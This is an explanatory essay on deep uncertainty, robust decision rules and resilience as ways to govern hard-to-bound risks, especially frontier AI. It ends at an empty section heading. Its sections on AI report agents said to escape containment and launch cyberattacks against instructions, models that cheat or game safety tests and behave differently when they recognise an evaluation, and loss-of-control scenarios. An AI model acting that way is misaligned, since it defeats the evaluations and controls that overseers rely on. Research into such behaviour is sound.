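# Deep uncertainty and resilience as frameworks for governing risks that are hard to bound

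## Why some risks cannot be given reliable probabilities

Governments, companies and insurers usually manage a danger by estimating how likely it is and how much harm it would do. For some dangers, nobody can produce estimates that other experts accept. The harm may cross borders and have no obvious upper limit, and the danger may change while officials are still drafting rules for it. Two frameworks exist for such cases. Decision making under deep uncertainty (DMDU) is a family of methods that compare policies across many plausible futures instead of optimising for one forecast. Resilience is the ability of a system to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Both have a longer record in fields such as water supply and disaster planning, but researchers and officials now also apply them to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

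### What ordinary risk assessment needs

Ordinary risk assessment multiplies likelihood by severity. Where several outcomes are possible, the analyst adds up the products:

expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

Here p is the probability of an outcome over some period and L is the loss if it happens. Suppose an insurer covers 100,000 houses. If one house in 500 burns each year and the average fire costs $50,000, the insurer can expect 200 fires and $10 million in claims, or $100 a house. Fires in different houses are mostly independent, so the yearly count will seldom fall far outside 170 to 230. The insurer can charge a little over $100 a house and stay in business.

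The sum works because house fires have much the same causes from year to year, the insurer has records of thousands of past fires, and a fire can rarely cost much more than the house and its contents. More generally, Marchau and colleagues (2019) write in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* that the past is a fair guide to the future when change is slow and the parts of a system are not too tightly connected.

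### From risk to deep uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty, which everyday speech treats as the same thing. He used "risk" for unknowns that people can calculate as a probability times a loss, and "uncertainty" for the rest, to which nobody can reliably attach a probability.

Knight's remainder is large, and it helps to know what exactly is missing. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study for the American research institute RAND, took the phrase "deep uncertainty" from a talk by the economist Kenneth Arrow on climate policy and gave it a definition of their own. Uncertainty is deep, on their account, when at least one of the following is unknown to the analysts or in dispute among the people who must decide:

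- the model that describes how the parts of the system affect one another;
- the probability distributions for the main variables in that model;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

Deep uncertainty exists when equally qualified experts hold to different models, even if each is confident. It can also persist after the event. After floods struck the Thai city of Hat Yai in November 2025, published estimates of the loss ranged from about $770 million to several billion dollars. Lounkaew (2026), in *From Risk to Polyuncertainty*, reads that spread as a failure to agree on all three items. Part of the spread comes from counting different things, such as the trade lost by firms that were not flooded, but what to count is also a question of value.

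An analyst can still assign a probability to a deeply uncertain event, but the number is hard to rely on because no adequate record exists to check it against. Bayesian decision analysis, which statisticians developed into a practical tool from the 1950s, routinely expresses degrees of belief as probabilities and looks for the policy with the best expected result. Lempert and colleagues accept that such tools work well on narrower problems, but they object on practical grounds to using them under deep uncertainty. When several people share a decision and hold different beliefs, the analysis can stall before it starts. If they do agree on one set of probabilities, the recommended policy may fit those numbers so closely that it fails when events turn out differently.

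Between known odds and total ignorance there are intermediate steps. Marchau and colleagues use a scale of four levels, with everyday examples for each.

| Level | What the decision-maker knows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One future, clear enough to plan for | Postal delivery |
| 2 | Several futures, each with a probability | Which supermarket queue to join |
| 3 | A few plausible futures, without probabilities | Keeping an umbrella in the car |
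| 4 (deep uncertainty) | Many plausible futures and competing models (4a), or only that the future is unknown (4b) | Choosing a profession |

The events that the writer Nassim Taleb calls black swans belong to Level 4b. They have an extreme impact, nothing in the past pointed to them, and people can explain them only afterwards.

### Three features that defeat ordinary assessment

Effects that cross borders are hard to assess because no single authority sees the whole system. At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, power failed across mainland Spain and Portugal, Andorra and parts of south-west France. Tens of millions of people lost electricity for about ten hours, and eight died. Lounkaew recounts that a panel of 49 experts found no single cause. Gaps in voltage control, differing regulation practices and generators disconnecting one after another turned a local disturbance into a system-wide one. An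 assessment of one power station, or of one country's grid, would have missed most of that sequence.

Expected losses are hard to calculate when the possible loss has no credible upper limit. A one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 billion adds $1,000 to the expected loss, while the same chance of losing $1 trillion adds $1 million. If nobody knows how large the worst case could be, the total depends on the outcomes people know least about. Statisticians call losses fat-tailed when rare extremes dominate the total in this way. The financial crisis of 2008–09 is an example. An investor in one bank can lose no more than the investment, but nobody could have set such a limit on the losses from a decline across the whole world economy. The speed and severity of the crisis caught policymakers unprepared. Alan Greenspan, a former head of the US central bank, told Congress in October 2008, "I found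 a flaw in the model". Marchau and colleagues note that he had relied on it for 40 years, with a good deal of evidence that it worked. A long record gives little protection if the worst case has not yet occurred in it.

A hazard may also change in the time it takes to govern it. In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender, disclosed a $1.8 billion loss on a Wednesday. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, nearly a quarter of all deposits, and were waiting to withdraw another $100 billion. The run took about eight hours, by Lounkaew's account, and spread through venture-capital networks and social media, whereas earlier runs had spread through queues at branches. Past bank runs were a poor guide to the speed of this one, and supervisors had roughly a working day to react.

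### Why advanced AI appears to have all three

AI risks cross borders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review that drew on more than 100 experts, points out that developers build AI systems in one country and users run them in many others, so harm may occur far from the developer (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). A small number of models, mostly American and Chinese, support services in health care, finance and education, and a fault in one model can appear in all of them at once. The *Preliminary Report* to the United Nations found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, so few governments can check for such faults themselves (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

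The evidence for losses without a ceiling is thinner. Bengio and colleagues describe "loss of control" scenarios, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that AI systems at the time lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant areas. By September 2026, Bengio, the review's chair, was more alarmed. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio (2026) described AI agents (systems that plan and act towards goals with little supervision) that had escaped containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks against instructions. He added that the leading companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks and offer no convincing technical solutions.

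This evidence does not provide an estimate of how much could be lost. Incidents so far have been far smaller than the outcomes people fear, and extrapolating from one to the other relies on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. The evidence does give reason to doubt any stated maximum loss, especially for open-weight models, because their developers publish the numerical parameters for anyone to download and cannot recall them afterwards.

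The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Major legislation usually takes years. If the trend held for three years, the length of those tasks would grow by a factor of about 35 at the slower rate and 512 at the faster one. A legislator who begins work on a bill today cannot say how capable AI systems will be when it takes effect, or whether the trend will hold at all. Some existing rules already fit the technology less well than when they were written. They set a developer's duties by the computing power used to train a model, and, as Bengio and colleagues observe, developers have since found large gains from using more computing power when the model answers a question.

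### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem for governments the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their effects appears slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early on weak evidence may lock in useless or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to harm. Secrecy makes the problem worse because developers know what data they used, what went wrong during development and how their models did in internal tests, but officials often do not.

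The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses the same term but stresses only that by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to decide. The fuller version does not favor early action as clearly as that wording does, because a bad early rule can also do harm. Much depends on which mistake a government could undo. Waiting is less useful here than in slower fields, since a careful study of one generation of models may appear when the next is already in use. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026) point out in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* that firms and public bodies are adopting AI in the meantime, so waiting is also a decision.

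Bengio and colleagues report an "evaluation gap", meaning that the results of tests before release do not reliably predict what happens in use. In one study they review, researchers adjusted language models to sound warm or empathetic. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as the more reliable versions.

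More recent work finds that the gap between behavior in tests and in real use can run in either direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions or obstacles during long tasks, in safety tests at OpenAI and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but describing the evaluation's purpose moved the scores substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving them in opposite directions.

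A small experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed the model in a test environment where it could cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt opened with a line describing the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. The finding may not conflict with the OpenAI result, because the added line told the model it was in a benchmark and also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

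These results suggest that test error varies in size and even in sign from one model and test to another, so a regulator could not correct for it by subtracting a fixed margin. The error also changes over time. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months, so a correction could have become wrong in that time.

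### Robust policies and resilience

One response is to choose policies that depend less on the missing probabilities. A robust policy performs acceptably, compared with its alternatives, over a wide range of plausible futures. Lempert and colleagues propose that analysts generate hundreds to millions of scenarios by computer, search them for the conditions in which a candidate policy does badly, and revise the policy accordingly. The resulting policies are often adaptive, meaning that their designers plan from the outset to adjust them as new information comes in. The process takes time and money, and the policy it favours may well perform worse than the best one for the future that occurs. Marchau and colleagues expect the effort to be worthwhile when the uncertainty is deep, the system is complex and decision-makers have many options. When there are only a few options, simpler methods are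 usually enough.

The other response is to assume that some harm will occur and prepare for it. Bengio and colleagues expect that safeguards will fail to prevent some AI-related incidents, and they list measures that would help a society absorb them: stronger critical infrastructure, tools that detect AI-generated content, and institutions with the capacity to respond to new threats. Preparing this way requires a less exact forecast than prevention does. A hospital that can work from paper records for a week is better prepared for a cyberattack, a faulty software update or a power cut, even if its managers do not know which is coming.

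DMDU is a way of choosing policies, whereas resilience is a property that people build into a hospital, a power grid or a society. A ministry could run a full DMDU analysis and decide to ban a product, even though the ban would not help anyone recover from a shock. It could also spend heavily on backup systems without considering alternatives, and become more resilient but spend more than it should have. Analysts can combine the two by including resilience measures among the candidate policies and testing whether they are worth their cost in enough of the futures considered.

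## Choosing a policy without agreed probabilities

Comparing policies across many futures produces a grid of results, from which someone still has to choose a policy. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for making this choice, only some of which need probabilities. The rules can lead to different policies even when everyone accepts the same results.

### Three rules applied to one table

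Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, describes the standard table for such decisions, with one row for each available action, one column for each way the world might turn out, and the result in each cell. In the example below, a government is choosing a policy for frontier AI, and the figures are invented net benefits to society. Staged licensing would require developers to get a new permit for each large step up in capability.

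| Policy | Harmless future | Troubled future | Severe future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 100 | 40 | −200 |
| Staged licensing | 80 | 60 | −40 |
| Halt | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Let v(a, s) be the net benefit of policy a in future s, and p(s) the probability of that future. The expected-value rule selects the policy with the highest

EV(a) = p(s₁)v(a, s₁) + p(s₂)v(a, s₂) + … + p(sₙ)v(a, sₙ)

If the government assigns probabilities of 0.70 to the harmless future, 0.25 to the troubled one and 0.05 to the severe one, light rules score 70, staged licensing 69 and the halt 9.5. If it moves five percentage points from the harmless future to the severe one, light rules fall to 55 and staged licensing to 63. With the troubled future held at 25%, staged licensing scores higher than light rules once the probability of the severe future exceeds about 5.6%.

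Few people could tell a 5% chance from a 6% one for an event without precedent. A small error near the switching point matters little, because the two policies are worth about the same there. A large error is more serious, since a government that chose light rules gives up 26 units if the true chance is 20%.

The maximin rule, which the mathematician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, needs no probabilities. The analyst finds the worst result of each policy and selects the policy whose worst result is best:

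choose a to maximise min over s of v(a, s)

The worst results of the three policies are −200, −40 and 0, so maximin selects the halt. It would do so even if the severe future had a one-in-a-billion chance, and if the future is harmless, the halt leaves society 70 units worse off than staged licensing would.

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, is less drastic. Regret is the gap between a policy's result in a given future and the result of the best available policy for that future:

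R(a, s) = max over b of v(b, s) − v(a, s)

The rule selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

| Policy | Regret if harmless | Regret if troubled | Regret if severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light rules | 0 | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Staged licensing | 20 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Halt | 90 | 50 | 0 | 90 |

Staged licensing wins. It is the best policy in only one of the three futures, but it is never far behind.

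### How the list of futures changes the answer

An analyst has to decide which futures to include in the table before applying any of these rules. If the analyst leaves out the severe future as too speculative, the worst results become 40, 60 and 10, and the maximin choice changes from the halt to staged licensing. Under minimax regret, light rules and staged licensing tie, each with a largest regret of 20. A government that adopted maximin to avoid arguing about probabilities would have to argue about whether the severe future is plausible enough to include, and its choice of policy would depend on the answer. Expected value has the same weakness in a milder form, because leaving a future out amounts to giving it a probability of zero.

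Minimax regret also depends on which policies are in the table, a defect that the statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out in 1954. A fourth policy, a subsidised race to build more capable systems, might have results of 300, −50 and −400. Its largest regret would be 400, so the rule would not select it. But it would raise the best result in the harmless future to 300, and the largest regret would then be 220 for staged licensing and 200 for light rules. Light rules would replace staged licensing as the better of the two under the rule, only because the table now included an option that nobody should take.

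Applied researchers have tried to make the list of futures less arbitrary by starting from the decision. Helgeson describes a stylised study of Boston's water supply in which Casey Brown and colleagues first required the reservoirs to have a 95% chance of meeting demand in any year. They then worked backwards to find the combinations of rainfall and temperature at which the existing system would miss that standard. This left two futures, "too dry" and "wet enough", so climate scientists had to judge only how likely the climate was to cross the line between them. But "too dry" covers everything from a slight shortfall to a disastrous one, and losing that detail matters a great deal when a danger has no clear upper limit.

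### Satisficing and info-gap robustness

The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people with limited knowledge and time should look for an option that is good enough, which he called satisficing. The decision-maker sets a minimum result r and accepts any policy for which

v(a, s) ≥ r in every future s

Both staged licensing and the halt pass if r is −50. If r is 50, no policy passes, and analysts then often relax the test so that a policy has to pass in only a stated share of the futures.

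Info-gap decision theory, which the Israeli engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed, combines satisficing with a best guess. Let u be the uncertain quantity, ũ the best guess at it, and U(α, ũ) the set of values within a distance α of that guess. The robustness of policy a is the largest error in the guess that the policy can tolerate while still meeting the requirement:

α̂(a, r) = the largest α for which v(a, u) ≥ r for every u in U(α, ũ)

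In the illustrative case, u is the chance of the severe future, the best guess for u is 5%, and a policy must have an expected net benefit of at least 50. Light rules meet this requirement until u reaches 11.7%, so their robustness is 6.7 percentage points. Staged licensing meets it until u reaches 20.8%, a robustness of 15.8 points. The halt fails even at 5%. Engineers have used the method for structures under uncertain wind and earthquake loads, and the ecologist Mark Burgman used it to plan the protection of the orange-bellied parrot, an endangered Australian bird.

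Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher, called info-gap a "voodoo decision theory". His main objection is that the search spreads outwards from the best guess and stops at the first failure. Under severe uncertainty that guess is likely to be badly wrong, so a policy can look robust because the analyst tested it only against possibilities close to a wrong guess. In the example, the calculation does not show that the halt would do better than staged licensing if the severe future had a 60% chance. Sniedovich also proved that info-gap robustness is a form of maximin, although Ben-Haim had presented it as something different.

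Ben-Haim replied that a true worst-case analysis requires a known worst case, which often does not exist, whereas info-gap measures only how much error in the best guess a policy can tolerate before its results become unacceptable. No better estimate is available, and it is useful to know how wrong the guess can be. This defence works for a beam or a bird population, where measurements keep the guess reasonably close to the truth. Sniedovich's argument is stronger when little evidence supports the guess, and info-gap provides no way to distinguish the two situations.

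In *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (2015), Jonathan Herman and colleagues applied regret-based and satisficing measures of robustness, including one from info-gap, to water supply in the Research Triangle of North Carolina. Different measures led to substantially different plans. For this case, the team recommended satisficing on several requirements at once, with thresholds that the water managers had carefully set.

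In *Robustness Metrics* (2018), Cameron McPhail and colleagues used cases from Adelaide, Lake Como and a stylised stretch of the Rhine to explain much of the disagreement between robustness measures. The measures differ in whether they use absolute results or regret, in which futures they count (all of them, the worst one or some group in between), and in how they combine the results into one number. They tend to rank policies similarly when one policy is better in almost every future, and differently when policies do well in different futures, which is also when a government most needs help choosing. Choosing a measure therefore involves a judgement about how cautious to be, and the people responsible for the decision ought to make it openly.

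### The case for using probabilities anyway

Many statisticians and philosophers think it is a mistake to look for decision rules that do not use probabilities. Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, gave an early version of their argument in 1926. He measured a person's degrees of belief by the bets the person would accept, and noted that anyone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability would accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. For example, someone who pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it does not, spends $1.20 and gets back $1 either way.

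Savage extended the argument from bets to decisions in general in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He listed conditions that a reasonable person's preferences should meet. One of them, the sure-thing principle, can be illustrated by a businessman deciding whether to buy a property before an election. If he would buy it knowing that one party will win, and would also buy it knowing that the other will, he should buy it without waiting for the result. Savage proved that anyone who meets all the conditions chooses as if they had a single set of probabilities and were maximising expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how much they value each possible outcome. On this view, a government's choices still rely on probabilities even if it refuses to state them.

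If the figures in the illustrative table already reflect how much the government cares about each outcome, the halt has the highest expected value only when the severe future has a probability of at least 56%, however the remaining probability is divided among the other futures. A minister who chooses the halt by maximin may never mention a probability, but an opponent can fairly ask whether the minister believes the severe future is that likely.

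Scenario methods face a similar criticism. Suppose an analyst tests light rules on 1,000 simulated futures and counts how often the net benefit is positive. If light rules fail only in severe futures, they pass in 95% of cases when 50 of the futures are severe, but in only half when 500 are. The share of severe futures acts as a probability that nobody has had to defend. Practitioners can partly answer this criticism by reporting the conditions in which a policy fails instead of how often it fails, and by asking how likely those conditions are only afterwards, as in the Boston study. They still have to choose the range of conditions to simulate.

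Numerical forecasts can also be more informative than verbal ones when an event has no close precedent. On 15 December 2021, forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 at 34%. By 11 February 2022 they had raised it to 70%, and the invasion began on 24 February. Over the same weeks, commentators in major outlets wrote that an invasion was unlikely or would not happen. The forecast did not prove that Russia would invade, but it rose early enough to be useful.

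Ramsey and Savage established less than people sometimes claim. A person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1% and one who puts it at 50% can both be coherent. The theory gives each of them a consistent way to act, but it does not settle which of them a government should listen to.

### Ellsberg and sets of probabilities

Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, published the best-known challenge to Savage's conditions in 1961. In his example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone draws one ball, and a correct bet on its colour wins a prize. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

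No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring red to black implies that red is more likely, but preferring "black or yellow" to "red or yellow" implies that black is more likely, since yellow wins in both bets. People seem to prefer known odds (30 in 90 for red, then 60 in 90 for "black or yellow") to unknown ones.

Ellsberg collected his answers informally, but later laboratory experiments repeatedly found the same pattern. What people do does not settle what they ought to do, and defenders of Savage regard the pattern as an error, like a mistake in arithmetic. Ellsberg replied that many thoughtful people, including Savage himself, kept to their choices after he had shown them the conflict.

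One way to accommodate such people is to describe beliefs by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler turned this idea of imprecise probabilities into a decision rule in 1989. For each policy, find the lowest expected value that any distribution in the set P produces, and choose the policy for which that figure is highest:

choose a to maximise min over p in P of EVₚ(a)

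Suppose advisers agree only that the severe future has a chance between 5% and 10% and that the troubled one has a chance of 25%. Across this set of distributions, the lowest expected values are 55 for light rules, 63 for staged licensing and 9 for the halt. The rule selects the policy with the highest of these values, staged licensing, so the advisers don't need to agree on an exact probability for the severe future. The rule is the same as expected value if the set contains a single distribution, and becomes maximin if it contains every possible distribution. Most of the argument is therefore about the limits of the set, which is progress if people can agree on a range more easily than on a number.

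### Weitzman's result on fat-tailed losses

The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that even someone who is willing to use probabilities may find that expected value gives no usable answer.

Weitzman's argument concerns how much a society should pay today to have one more unit of consumption in a future that climate change may have damaged. Let C be future consumption as a share of today's. In a standard economic model an extra unit is worth C^(−η), where η measures aversion to risk, so the unit is worth more the poorer people are. The amount to pay is then proportional to the average of C^(−η) over all possible futures. In outline, the derivation has three steps:

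1. Write C as e^Y, so that Y is the growth or decline of consumption on a logarithmic scale. If Y follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with known mean μ and known spread σ, the average of e^(−ηY) is exp(−ημ + η²σ²/2), which is finite.
2. Nobody knows σ for a change without precedent. An analyst who estimates it from limited data has to average over the values it might have, and this turns the normal distribution into a Student's t distribution. Its tails are fat: the probability of an extreme decline shrinks only as a power of its size.
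3. As Y falls, the value e^(−ηY) grows exponentially. An exponential outgrows any power, so ever-worse outcomes keep adding more to the average, and the total has no finite limit.

Taken literally, the result implies that society should give up almost everything to protect itself against the tail. Weitzman did not take it literally and instead put a floor under consumption, linked to the value people place on avoiding death. The answer then depends heavily on where the floor is, as he showed, and no data could establish which floor is right. With η = 2, for example, a one-in-a-billion chance that consumption falls to a millionth of its present level adds 1,000 to an average that would otherwise be about 1. If the worst case is a fall to one hundredth, the same chance adds 0.00001.

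William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the result holds only under special conditions. The tail has to be fat enough, and the value of an extra unit of consumption has to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus thought the second condition unreasonable because it implies that society should pay without limit to remove a tiny chance of disaster, such as a deadly asteroid strike. In his own climate model, ruin required several things to go wrong at once, including governments failing to respond once the damage became apparent.

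Nordhaus's reply removes the infinity but leaves much of the practical difficulty. If the result of a cost-benefit study depends on an assumption about the worst 0.01% of outcomes, more precision about the other 99.99% hardly helps. His point about responding in time is stronger for policy, and it suggests asking whether people would notice any given danger early and still be able to act.

### What experts estimate for AI

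Experts have made many estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalysed a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), a panel estimated, in May and June 2026, the probability of a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years.

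The Forecasting Research Institute had earlier brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI and asked them to find out why. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that the worried participants were all experts in the field, while most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The institute also ran a months-long tournament in 2022. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) consider it the most elaborate exercise of its kind.

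| Who estimated | Outcome | Median or group estimate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date | 5% (middle 90% of answers: 0% to 70%) | Kauk |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% (middle half: 0.25% to 12%) | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Worried experts | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | Forecasting Research Institute |
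| Sceptics | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.12% | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI experts, 2026 | Over 10% of people killed, by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |

The estimates vary partly because the questions differ. Killing a tenth of humanity is less extreme than extinction, and "disempowerment" need not involve any deaths. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes the same point about well-known individuals' estimates, which range from 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. But the worried experts and the sceptics answered the same question, and their estimates still differ by a factor of about 170.

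The form of a question can matter more than its content. According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s …* (2025), respondents to one of the institute's surveys gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, when asked for a percentage. A version that asked for odds of "1 in X" produced a median of about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. If respondents held settled beliefs about the probability, the medians would not differ this much.

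AI systems do not provide an independent check on the researchers' answers. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models referred to surveys, experts or forecasters in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that they are probably repeating what people have published, which could create a false appearance of consensus.

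Experts and superforecasters agree more closely about smaller harms. In the institute's 2026 panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Forecasters can compare such an event with past accidents and cyberattacks. They disagree most about outcomes far beyond anything on record.

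### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should disregard estimates of existential risk from AI. They write that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in three ways. The first is to use the record of similar events, as car insurers do, but no past event resembles human extinction through AI. The second is to use a reliable theory. Astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to large ones because the system is purely physical, but no such theory exists for AI. The third is to use personal judgement, which a forecaster can support only with a good record on other questions.

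They then show that a forecaster's good record is little evidence of accuracy on rare events. In their example, forecaster F always knows and states the true probability. Forecaster G knows it too but never states a figure below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that F scores better than G, and under another, about a trillion. Scoring rules severely penalize understating a risk, which gives an unsure forecaster a reason to state a higher figure.

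Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect selection bias, because people who fear AI are more likely to study its dangers. Consistent with this, 59 participants in a February 2026 summit of leaders and thinkers on existential risk gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, five times the median of the AI researchers in 2023. But people outside that community also fear AI. In the Institute for Security and Technology's September 2026 survey, *AI and the Future of National Security*, 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more.

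Their case against precise estimates is strong, but the policy they draw from it is less secure. They recommend measures that fit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, and they reject restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. The claim that restrictions are likely to increase the risk is itself a forecast about an unprecedented situation, with no better record or theory behind it than the forecasts they criticise. A symmetrical test would also require a policy to do acceptably if the risk is high.

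The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* partly addresses this problem by listing "no regret" policies that should help whatever happens, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. It acknowledges that other measures could help or harm, depending on how AI develops. Releasing powerful models openly spreads the means of defence if AI develops like earlier technologies, but it could make a superintelligent system harder to control. The paper advises governments to pursue such measures cautiously and be ready to change course. It is hard to see how anyone could recommend open release, even cautiously, without some view of how likely the dangerous case is. The institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from May 2026, still favours resilience over exceptional state powers.

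In the illustrative table, the choice of policy depends on which probabilities are used. If the severe future stands for an AI catastrophe and the troubled future stays at 25%, expected value favours light rules at the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% and staged licensing at the worried experts' 20%. A government that applied Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule to every probability from 0% to 70%, the range that covers the middle 90% of the researchers' estimates, would choose the halt.

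Suppose the severe losses are 100 times larger, −20,000 under light rules and −4,000 under staged licensing. Staged licensing is then the best choice even at the sceptics' estimate, and the halt is best at any probability above about 1.6%. The size of the loss matters as much as its probability, but the surveys barely cover it, so people who agree on the probability could still disagree about the policy. They could also disagree about the halt itself. The table assumes that a halt works and has no severe consequences of its own, which Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute.

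### Putting a price on imagined disasters

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the US government get better loss estimates by asking insurers to calculate what hypothetical AI disasters would cost. The proposal is based on an exercise that the US Treasury runs under a 2002 terrorism-insurance law. Each year officials write one detailed scenario, and insurers calculate their losses from it. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Most insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. Their estimated losses from one hypothetical attack on nuclear power plants totalled more than $240 billion.

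The terrorism programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year, so a trial for AI would be cheap. It might be useful even if the loss figures were poor, because writing a detailed scenario prompts people to think of countermeasures. Carpenter and colleagues note that terrorism seemed uninsurable in the autumn of 2001 and that a private market now exists. But the federal government still covers most of the extreme losses, so the precedent is better evidence that insurers can work with such scenarios than that they can bear the risk.

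The exercise estimates what a disaster would cost if it happened, but not how likely it is. Carpenter and colleagues expect the discipline of underwriting to reduce attention to implausible catastrophes, but a loss figure alone cannot do that, because the cost of even an absurd scenario can be carefully calculated.

An earlier paper supplies the missing step. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose that one team invent scenarios and that underwriters, working independently, assign each a likelihood as well as a loss. They model the total loss up to time t as

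X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

where N(t) is the number of disasters by that time and each Z is the loss from one of them. In the simplest version the expected total is the average number of disasters multiplied by the average loss. Repeated rounds move events from the unimagined to the imagined, so the estimate covers more of what could happen.

The underwriters' likelihoods would still be judgements about events with no past record, and Narayanan and Kapoor's objections apply to them in full. But the scenarios would make those judgements specific enough to argue about. An underwriter who gives a cyberattack on cloud providers a 1% chance can explain which defences would have to fail, but researchers often cannot explain a 5% chance of extinction in this way.

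Insurers' estimates are also least dependable for the largest disasters. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that AI catastrophes could be global and could set off one another, unlike an attack at a known address. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the AI developer Anthropic warned investors in its IPO filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the insurance market's capacity. Underwriters are careful partly because their employers lose money when their estimates are wrong, but that incentive weakens once a loss exceeds what the insurer could pay.

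## Testing policies against thousands of simulated futures

Robust Decision Making (RDM), which RAND researchers developed, is a repeatable procedure for finding the simulated futures in which a policy fails. Analysts first identify which of the conditions that make it fail affect the choice, and only then ask how likely those conditions are.

The method grew partly out of an argument over combat simulations. In April 1982, after Argentine forces landed on the Falkland Islands and while a British task force was sailing south, RAND researchers who distrusted the simulations challenged colleagues who favoured them to predict how the war would go. The colleagues declined, saying that the models were for "insight", and the sceptics wondered what such insight was worth. Steven Bankes, also at RAND, offered an answer in 1993. He distinguished between models that gather the known facts about a system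 and can stand in for it once validated, and exploratory models, which only work out what follows from given assumptions. An exploratory model can show that a policy fails under many plausible assumptions, which is useful to know even if nobody can say which assumptions are correct. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) similarly describes the aim of robust decision making (RDM) as better decisions rather than better predictions.

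### The steps of an analysis

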